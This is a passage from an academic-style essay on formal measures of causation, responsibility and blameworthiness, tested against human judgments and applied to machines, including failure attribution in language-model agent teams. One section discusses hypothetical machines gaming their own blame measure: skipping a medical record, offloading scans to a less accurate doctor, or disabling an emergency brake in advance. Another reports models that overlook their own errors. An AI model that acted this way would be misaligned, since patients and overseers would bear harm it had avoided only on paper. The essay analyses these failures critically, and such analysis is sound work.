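Adding criticality improves the fit a good deal, though the combined accounts also benefit from weights that Lagnado and colleagues adjusted to fit the data. The last two rows are almost equal, so the overall fit on these cases hardly distinguishes the 1/(k+1) rule from the but-for test. Unlike the 1/(k+1) rule, the but-for test treats a player one change from being decisive the same as a player two changes away.

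The first row counts against Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of degree of blameworthiness, although the experiment was not about it. A player's chance of being decisive equals the reduction in risk used in that definition, provided that his result does not affect the others'. Suppose a team has three players, and each of the other two has a 1/2 chance of success. If all three have to succeed, a player is decisive when both of the others succeed, which has a probability of 1/4. If one success is enough, he is decisive when both of the others fail, which also has a probability of 1/4. The reduction in risk is therefore the same in both cases, but people think a player matters much more when all three have to succeed.

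This suggests that people may think about risk differently, but it does not refute the degree of blameworthiness. The participants were judging players who tried and failed, not people who chose to do something wrong, and the researchers had to assume what the players believed about one another. Lagnado and colleagues mention another measure, the proportion by which a player's failure lowers the team's chance of winning. In the first team, the player's failure lowers that chance from 1/4 to 0, a reduction of 100 percent. In the second, the chance falls from 1 to 3/4, a reduction of 25 percent. This measure fits participants' ratings of criticality much better.

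### What people infer about the agent

The team games deliberately left out what the players intended. Cushman's 2008 experiments suggested that people weigh intentions and outcomes differently when judging wrongness than when deciding on punishment. In *The dice are cast*, Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Kareev (2010) separated intentions from outcomes with a game in which three computer players each chose one of three dice. The dice differed in price and in their chances of a high number, and the team won if the total was high enough. The choice of die showed a player's intended contribution, and the roll determined the actual one. Both affected participants' judgments, but more participants relied on the choice than on the roll, contrary to an earlier study by Cushman and colleagues.

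This supports Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's decision to keep causation, blameworthiness and intention separate. It also suggests that no single formula for combining them will match everyone's judgments, because some people give more weight to luck than others do.

The evidence on trolley problems is less direct. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite experiments that Kleiman-Weiner published with other colleagues in 2015. Participants found it more permissible to divert the trolley when more people were on the main track. When only one person was on the main track, they found it more permissible to save him if he was the bystander's brother. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner infer that people consider the bystander's utilities, since the bystander presumably values his brother's life more than a stranger's. But participants may have thought that people have special duties to their families. One could test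 this by replacing the brother with someone the bystander prefers for a bad reason, such as that person's race. If participants then found diverting the trolley no more permissible than for a stranger, special duties would be the better explanation.

Kleiman-Weiner and his colleagues also built a model of permissibility that combines utility with the agent's intentions, and tested it on judgments about many moral dilemmas. Its definition of intention gives the same answers in the standard examples as the one in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper, so the model's success would support both definitions but would not show which one handles the case of the student who wants good grades and a job.

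Judgements of praise are harder to fit. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow blame for an unintended bad outcome but no praise for an unintended good one. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) reports the same asymmetry, but only for people who made a decision, not for those who carried it out. Participants blamed a decision-maker when an action turned out badly but did not praise him when the same action turned out well. The formulas for blame and praise do not distinguish between these roles. They make an employee and his manager equally blameworthy if the employee could have refused as easily as the manager could have changed the plan, and with the same effect.

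*Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) argues that people examine an agent's state of mind more strictly before blaming him than before praising him. Blame harms its target and may provoke retaliation, while praise carries little risk. This seems to reverse Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, which requires intention for praise but not for blame. The two are compatible if people check carefully what a wrongdoer knew without requiring that he aimed at the harm. But if people often praise good results regardless of the motive, requiring intention for praise is too strict as a description of how they judge.

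People also use an action as evidence of what someone is like. *Lucky or clever?* (Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues, 2018) combines this evidence with how close the action was to being decisive, in a model that closely matched people's judgments in three experiments. The model also explains why a surprising action sometimes earns more credit than an expected one and sometimes less. A footballer who scores with an unlikely shot may seem brilliant or reckless, depending on what the shot suggests about how he will play in future.

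Halpern worked with Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues to test and extend this approach in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (2021). Chockler and Halpern's measure gives every vote for the winning side the same degree of responsibility. If people also judge character, a member who votes against her own party may seem more responsible than one who votes with it, because her vote reveals more about her.

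Xiang and co-authors reported in 2023 that judgments about people working together depended both on how hard each one tried and on whether trying harder could have changed the result. The 1/(k+1) rule leaves out effort. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition includes the effort an alternative would have required, but an agent who tried hard and failed gets credit only if his effort reduced the risk or meant the alternatives would have taken less extra effort.

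### Judging machines

When a person and an AI system cause harm together, it is less clear what people are judging, since they may disagree about whether the system has beliefs or aims. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which British and American participants read about a user and an AI system that both contributed to the hacking of a bank account. The researchers varied what each contributed. They asked separately how far each was a cause, how much each was to blame, how foreseeable the result was, and how likely the loss would have been without each contribution. The answers to the last question can be used to estimate how much removing a contribution would have reduced the risk, so the design could show whether blame for a machine depends on that reduction or on something else, such as foreseeability.

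*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) rejects the 1/(k+1) rule for dividing responsibility between a person and an intelligent system. The rule applies to a single past event, whereas a designer needs to know how much the person will contribute on average across many uncertain future events. The ResQu model uses information theory to estimate that average contribution. The objection is reasonable for designing a cockpit or a control room, but it has no bearing on whether the rule matches people's judgments after an accident.

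Researchers have also begun to examine how language models assign blame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses separate tasks for responsibility and blame because, according to psychological theories, someone can cause an outcome without being responsible for it, and can be responsible without being blameworthy. It also examines intermediate judgments, such as whether the agent had control. This is a better test than comparing final verdicts, since a model could match people's verdict that someone is to blame while overlooking his excuse.

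### When the name of an act matters

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions assume that an agent's utilities depend on outcomes. Experiments with economic games cast doubt on this. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide money with another player, who has no say. People behave less selfishly when the selfish option is called stealing than when the same division is described as not giving, which would not happen if they cared only about the final amounts. Capraro, Halpern and Perc review such findings in *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* and argue that economists need models in which preferences can depend on the language used to describe an action.

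A concern for fairness does not solve the problem, because the final division is equally fair whatever one calls the transfer. Suppose Ann is willing to "take" £5 from Ben but not to "steal" it. If the only variables are the amounts of money, no single utility function can explain both choices. A utility function that explains the taking makes refusing to steal the worse option. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition then gives the plainly wrong result that she did not intend to refuse, because she had an alternative that was better by her own utilities.

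The framework can handle Ann's choice if the modeller adds a variable for whether her act counts as stealing and gives stealing a large negative utility. Refusing then becomes the better option, and the definition counts it as intended. But the modeller has to know in advance which words matter to Ann, and an investigator who records only the payments would miss the reason for her choice.

Language can also affect blame by making an action more unpleasant. If someone finds a contribution more unpleasant to pay when it is called a "tax", his degree of blameworthiness for not helping falls, as it did for the man on the beach who despised the swimmer.

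### Who is wrong when people and definitions disagree

If a definition is meant to describe how people judge, a reliable mismatch with their judgments counts against it. The 1/(k+1) rule is incomplete as a description, because people also consider criticality, the size of errors and the number of ways someone could have been decisive. If the definition is meant as a guide, it matters whether people have good reasons for judging differently.

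People seem to be right about D and C. D could have become decisive in more ways than C, and there is no good reason for a measure to count only the smallest set of changes. That would be a strong argument for changing the rule even without the experiment.

The proportional measure of risk fits people's judgments about teams better than Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure does, but it is worse for judging doctors. Suppose a doctor withholds a treatment that would have raised a dying patient's chance of survival from zero to one in a million. This removes 100 percent of the patient's chance, so by the proportional measure the doctor is as much to blame as one who withholds a certain cure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the reduction in risk, which here is one in a million and is a far better guide to how much the decision mattered.

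Whether it is reasonable to treat "taking" and "stealing" differently depends on what the words convey. If Ann knows that the two acts differ only in name, she can hardly defend treating them differently. But an experimenter who labels an option "steal" may also be telling her that the money belongs to Ben, which is relevant. Her choices would then be consistent, and the model would be mistaken because it left out who owned the money.

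Cushman's results do not settle whether the gunman whose target bent down deserves a lighter sentence than the one who killed. Anyone who thinks luck should not matter already believes many people are mistaken. The dice experiment further weakens any appeal to popular opinion, because the participants disagreed about how much the roll should count.

Matching people's judgments matters most when a definition is used to communicate with them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) favours Chockler and Halpern's measure partly because Gerstenberg and Lagnado's experiment supported it, which is a sensible reason for using it in explanations. *Inference from Social Evaluation* examines the reverse process, in which people hear how much someone is to blame and infer what happened. Under the 1/(k+1) rule, a driver might get a low degree of responsibility only because several other drivers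 were just as reckless, but readers of an accident report may conclude from the low figure that he was careful or could have done little.

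## Whether a machine could decide by these definitions

If someone is given a low degree of responsibility in an accident report, a reader who doubts the figure can ask how the investigator calculated it, but a machine might act on such a figure before anyone has asked. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hoped that their framework would help with driverless cars, robots in nursing homes and software assistants, but these machines could use the definitions in different ways.

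A driverless car could work out its own degree of blameworthiness before deciding whether to overtake. It would need only the forward-looking definitions, but would have to finish within a fraction of a second. An insurer's program that judges the drivers in a collision has more time, but it has to estimate what each driver believed and what he would have lost by braking. Engineers who want to know which of the car's decisions led to a crash need neither estimate, and may be able to rerun the software with one decision changed.

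### Who chooses the inputs

In each case someone has to choose the variables. Depending on the definition, they also have to choose the probabilities, a default utility or the number N, which determines how far cost counts as an excuse. An invented hospital case shows how these choices combine. A program discharges a patient, who dies at home. Keeping her overnight would have cost 30 more and left her with a 0.01 chance of dying. Asking a doctor would have cost 2 more and left her with a 0.02 chance. The hospital puts her chance of dying after discharge at 0.04, while her family's expert puts it at 0.10.

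| Chance of death after discharge | Alternatives in the model | N | Program's degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Overnight stay | 40 | 0.0075 |
| 0.04 | Overnight stay or asking a doctor | 40 | 0.019 |
| 0.10 | Overnight stay | 40 | 0.0225 |
| 0.04 | Overnight stay | 1,000 | 0.029 |
| 0.10 | Overnight stay or asking a doctor | 1,000 | 0.087 |

If the hospital prefers the inputs in the top row and the family prefers those in the bottom row, the family's figure is more than eleven times the hospital's.

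Halpern regarded this dependence as an advantage because it shows what people disagree about. Medical evidence might settle how great the patient's risk was, and the hospital's procedures would show whether the program could have asked a doctor. No evidence will settle the moral question of how far the price of a bed excuses a death, but both sides can see that they are arguing about it.

The objection is that a modeller can pick a verdict first and then build a model that produces it. The hospital's lawyers need only leave out the doctor and choose a small N, and the result will still look like a neutral calculation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner considered a similar worry, that people might choose whichever alternatives suit them for the reference set. They replied that there are principled reasons for leaving some alternatives out. For example, people often compare what they do only with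 doing nothing.

Halpern's defence is convincing for a court, where the family's lawyers can point out the missing doctor. It is much weaker for a program that discharges patients at night using its manufacturer's inputs, which nobody has challenged. The hospital could reduce the problem by fixing N and the list of alternatives in advance, and by calculating a range of results instead of a single figure. If discharging a patient looks wrong on every reasonable set of inputs, it does not matter which set is used.

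Another input is how the machine makes decisions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents maximize expected utility, though they doubt that this is always the right rule and mention maximin, which chooses the action whose worst result is least bad. A robot built to follow maximin will sometimes choose an action that does not maximize expected utility. Their definition then implies that the robot did not intend what it did, although it acted as its designers planned.

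The philosopher Peter Vallentyne proposed that an agent's responsibility should depend partly on how likely the agent was to be disposed to act as he did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner objected that this is hard to determine, and that an autonomous machine's disposition should itself depend partly on what it would be responsible for. Vallentyne's proposal would therefore be circular for a machine that weighs its own blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure avoids this circularity because it compares the actions open to the machine without using the probability that it would choose each one.

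### How long the calculation takes

To calculate a degree of blameworthiness, a program solves the model's equations once for each action in each situation considered possible, and then adds up probabilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that this takes time polynomial in the number of situations and actions, so doubling the number of situations does not make the calculation unmanageable. Deciding whether an agent intended an act also takes polynomial time. But the number of situations can be very large. Twenty yes-or-no background variables allow more than a million situations, and thirty allow more than a billion.

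Deciding whether an act is part of a cause is harder. The program must determine whether *there is* a combination of events that includes the act, and a set of variables to hold fixed, such that changing the events removes the outcome, while *for every* smaller combination, changing the events does not remove it. Questions with this structure form the class Σ₂ᵖ, and this one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is among the hardest in the class. Proposed solutions to many hard problems, such as a large sudoku, can be checked quickly, but even checking a proposed cause may require a long search through its smaller parts.

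This result is about the worst case. A program can check for a but-for cause by changing the act and solving the equations again, and anything that passes is an actual cause. It needs the longer search only when the outcome would have happened anyway, as it would with a backup or two assassins. With ten marksmen, a computer can easily check all 1,023 combinations of shots. With a hundred fishermen, a program would need a shortcut, such as treating the men as interchangeable.

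Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding which outcomes an agent intended is as hard as deciding what is part of a cause, because the two problems have the same structure. They expect it to be manageable in practice, since an agent's utility usually depends on only a few outcomes. If there are twenty outcomes and no minimal set contains more than three of them, a program has to examine 1,350 sets instead of about a million. The assumption that only a few outcomes matter seems fair for Louis and his bomb. It is less safe for a general-purpose assistant, whose designers may not know how many outcomes affect what it does.

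These results favour blameworthiness as a guide for a machine that must decide quickly, because the machine can calculate it without working out what would count as an actual cause. Beckers's definition also requires the probability that an action would *cause* the outcome, at least when two actions make the outcome equally likely. The machine then has to judge causation in every situation on its list.

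### Learning the model from data

In 2018 Hammond and Belle tried to have a program learn the model, so that an expert would not have to build one for each case. They believed they were the first to propose this. Their program stored the probabilities in a diagram that excludes impossible combinations of values, such as a scan result when no scan took place. The time needed to calculate blameworthiness still grows exponentially with the number of variables, but the program can skip the combinations that the diagram excludes.

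| Experiment | Records | Yes-or-no variables | Conceivable combinations | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 100,000 | 12 | 4,096 | 52 |
| Management game | 7,446 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 4,800 |
| Trolley survey | 360 | 23 | 8,388,608 | 180 |

Hammond and Belle generated the lung cancer records artificially, from a published model of how doctors should decide. The program learned to favour the recommended decision at every stage, and it gave plausible degrees of blameworthiness. If a patient's cancer has not spread to the middle of the chest, surgery is the best treatment, but a false positive test leads doctors to avoid it. CT scans produce more false positives than a surgical examination. The program gave a degree of blameworthiness of 0.013 for relying on a scan alone and 0.000 for relying on the examination.

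To judge whether a result was plausible, they checked only that blame was zero where it should be and higher where one would expect it to be higher. They acknowledged that measuring correctness properly would probably require an extensive survey. People still chose the variables, stated which combinations were impossible and set N.

The program also relied on the assumption that the records include whatever directly influenced each decision. If surgeons operate mainly on patients who look strong, and nobody records how strong they look, surgery will seem safer than it would be for the other patients, and the program will overstate the blame for not operating on them. Learning from data therefore leaves some of the modeller's choices to whoever decides what to record.

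### The decisive error in a team of agents

Recent research on teams of language-model agents starts from the record of a particular failure. Each agent is a program that uses a language model to do part of a task, such as searching the web or writing code. When the team gives a wrong answer, its developers want to know which agent made the crucial mistake. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake *decisive* if the team failed but would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step. This is essentially the but-for test. If several mistakes meet it, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

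Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 teams of agents, and three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each. The labelling took 84 hours in all, or about 27 minutes per failure. The experts were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels and sometimes disagreed before discussing them. Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same mistakes. A model either read the whole record at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly split the record in half and chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake.

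The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for the agent but only 14.2 percent for the step, and some methods did worse than guessing. For an elaborate hand-designed team, the best accuracy for the step was 8.77 percent. The models tested are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of what current ones can do. But *DCFA* (2026) still reports that existing methods get worse on long records, and proposes analysing which steps depend on which.

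The definition itself also causes difficulties. Suppose a research agent looks up a figure for the wrong year at step 3, and at step 9 a calculating agent divides where it should have multiplied. The calculating agent would have made that mistake with any figure. Zhang and colleagues say that after a correction the later steps are adjusted "to ensure correctness". On that reading, correcting step 3 also removes the mistake at step 9, so the research agent gets all the blame.

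*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead lets the later steps run as they would after the correction. Correcting step 3 alone would then leave the bad calculation, and correcting step 9 alone would leave the wrong figure, so neither mistake is decisive and nobody is responsible under this definition. This is the case of the two assassins again. Halpern's definition of an actual cause handles it better, giving each mistake a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

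Choosing the earliest decisive error is also hard to justify as a judgment of responsibility. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* adopts the rule because the benchmark uses it. If one agent makes a slip and a second agent, whose only job is to check the work, misses it, both errors are decisive, but the rule always selects the first agent. *DCFA* defends focusing on the decisive error on the grounds that it is the best place to make a repair. But improving one checker may be much easier than preventing every slip it should catch.

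*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has no single correct explanation. When the researchers accepted several expert views of a failure and sampled each model's answers repeatedly, the models did well. This suggests that some of the low accuracy in 2025 came from insisting on one right answer. The result does not show that correcting the steps the models named would have saved the task, because experts can agree on a mistake that did not affect the outcome.

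### Running the failure again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that investigators should support a claim about which part of an agent's history caused its failure by changing the record at that point and letting the agent continue. Reading the record alone cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They cite a study that sorted failures into 14 types and found that one type, failures to verify work, was also frequent in successful runs.

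Some recent methods do make a change and run the system with it. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, DoVer edits a message or plan at a saved point and resumes from there, while Who&When Pro has produced 12,326 labelled failures by replaying runs with one deliberate error added to each. The location of an added error is certain, but a method that locates such errors well may do worse on the errors agents make by themselves.

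Running the change also requires restoring the original situation exactly, which is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated task at 24 points and restored it several times, using a fixed program instead of a language model to choose the actions. The restored runs all agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and at 20 points when they failed 20 percent of the time.

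The saved state had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, which determined when a tool would fail. In the language of causal models, restoring the state had changed the context, so any later difference might have come from that change instead of the investigator's correction. When the researchers saved the position too, every restored run matched the original. The earlier differences never affected the final score, so they would not have misled anyone interested only in success or failure, but such differences might if a language model were choosing the actions.

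A commercial language model can answer the same question differently each time, so an exact rerun may be impossible. Investigators can instead compare how often the team succeeds with and without the correction. If it succeeds in 14 of 20 corrected runs and 3 of 20 uncorrected ones, the correction raises the estimated chance of success by 0.55. This result is closer to the reduction in risk in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula than to a yes-or-no verdict on whether an error was decisive, and it may be more useful to an engineer.

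### A machine that tries to stay blameless

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* suggests that a machine could naturally use such definitions by trying to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. Beckers's definition suits this better than Braham and van Hees's, because it gives priority to making the outcome less likely. In the case of the two switches, a machine that only tried to avoid *causing* the explosion would have made the explosion certain.

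Even under Beckers's definition, the machine often cannot avoid responsibility. If it controls the trolley, it will be responsible for either five deaths or one, because it could have prevented those deaths by choosing differently. It therefore needs a rule for comparing responsibilities. If it minimised the sum of its degrees of responsibility for the separate deaths, it would pull the lever, but it would also kill one healthy patient for organs that could save five others.

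A machine built to avoid blame may also have no reason to gather information. Suppose a program has to give a patient one of two drugs. One will cure her and the other will kill her, and the program assigns each a 0.5 probability of being the fatal one. Her medical record shows which it is. If the model contains only the two drugs, choosing the other drug would not have lowered the risk of death. The program's degree of blameworthiness is therefore 0 whichever drug it picks, and by Beckers's definition it is not responsible for her death either. If it opens the record and gives her the right drug, its degree is again 0. Avoiding blame gives it no reason to look, although looking would raise her chance of survival from 0.5 to 1.

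One remedy is to include opening the record as an alternative in the model. If opening it has an extra cost of 2 and N is 100, the degree of blameworthiness for guessing is 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. This works only if the program has a realistic view of what the record might reveal. A stricter remedy is to judge the program by what it would have believed after reading the record, just as the doctor who left the drug warnings unread is judged by what he would have believed after reading them. The program cannot know in advance what those beliefs would be, but it can know that others will judge it by them. If it guesses, it has a 0.5 chance of choosing the fatal drug and being fully blameworthy, so it has a strong reason to read the record.

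Whether such a machine would leave hard decisions to others depends on how its designers describe the outcome. Suppose a program misses 5 percent of the tumours on a set of scans and the doctor on duty misses 15 percent. The table gives the program's degree of blameworthiness when a tumour is present, ignoring costs.

| Outcome to avoid | Program reads the scan | Program leaves it to the doctor |
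|---|---|---|
| The tumour goes unnoticed | 0 | 0.10 |
| The program overlooks the tumour | 0.05 | 0 |

If the outcome is that the tumour goes unnoticed, the program should leave the scan to the doctor only when she is more likely to find it. If the outcome is that *the program* overlooks the tumour, it can avoid blame by never reading a scan, which gives it a reason to leave scans to the doctor even when she is more likely to miss the tumour. This is awkward for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, because they could give the assassin a reason not to shoot only by using an outcome of the same kind, *the victim dies from my bullet*.

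A machine could also give up control in advance. If a driverless car switches off its emergency brake before setting out, it may be unable to prevent a later crash, in which case its degree of blameworthiness at the time of the crash is 0. One therefore has to evaluate switching off the brake as well, and sometimes the whole series of actions together, as with the poisoner who hires a backup. In teams, a fair division of blame can also penalize an agent for improving the result.

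A language model may judge its own conduct less strictly than that of others. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers presented the same wrong claim in mathematics or logic either as part of a model's own reasoning or as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models openly corrected the claim was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when it appeared to come from one of the other sources. An error in a calculation is not a moral failing, but a machine that overlooks its own errors will also underestimate the risks it creates.

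Designers can avoid many of these problems by having the machine aim to reduce harm and using its degree of blameworthiness as a check. A hospital program might choose the treatment it expects to be best for the patient and call a doctor whenever its degree of blameworthiness exceeded some limit. It would gain nothing by lowering a degree already within the limit. It could still have a reason not to look at a record that might raise the degree, so the hospital would have to require it to look.

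### Can a machine itself be to blame?

A machine can calculate a degree of blameworthiness even if it can't deserve blame itself. Whether it can is a separate dispute. For current AI systems, *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* treats the usual requirement of control as met whenever an action results from the correct operation of the system's program. This simplifies the definition, but a chess program would also meet the requirement.

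List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets a higher standard. Many people consider free will a precondition for moral responsibility. On List's account, a system has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and has causal control over its actions. Causal control requires that the system would not have acted as it did without the relevant belief or goal, and that with it, the system would act the same way in similar circumstances. A chess program does not qualify, because we can explain its moves just as well without treating it as an agent, but a system too complicated to explain without doing so might.

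List answers the objection that software never has a real choice because it follows deterministic rules. He argues that a system can have several possible actions when we describe it by its goals and beliefs, even if the state of every circuit allows only one, and that we already explain human choices this way. His conditions don't include consciousness, and he leaves open whether any existing system meets them.

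Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that responsibility should stay with people. Holding officials accountable works because they want to avoid penalties such as losing rank or income, or spending part of a limited life in prison. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears between people and an AI system. They think such arrangements result from how people design the technology and the institution, and so can be avoided. They recommend clear lines of accountability that end with people, and ways for staff to check that the systems they use are working properly.

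These positions are compatible, since a system could make choices in List's sense and still be a poor target for punishment. Fines and prison sentences influence people partly because people cannot switch off their dislike of them. A machine built to minimize its own blame might also be said to respond to a penalty, but its owner chose how much weight to give that penalty and may be able to remove it with an update.

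Counting a machine among those to blame can also reduce its owner's share of the blame. Suppose a company could at no cost have prevented an accident by testing its software properly, and the software could at no cost have prevented it by stopping. If the company is the only member of the group, its share of the blame is 1. If the software is a member too, the Shapley value gives each of them 1/2, although the company did nothing differently. The software cannot compensate the victim, so a court should divide the damages only among the people and organizations that can. Engineers can still include the software when they want to know what to repair.
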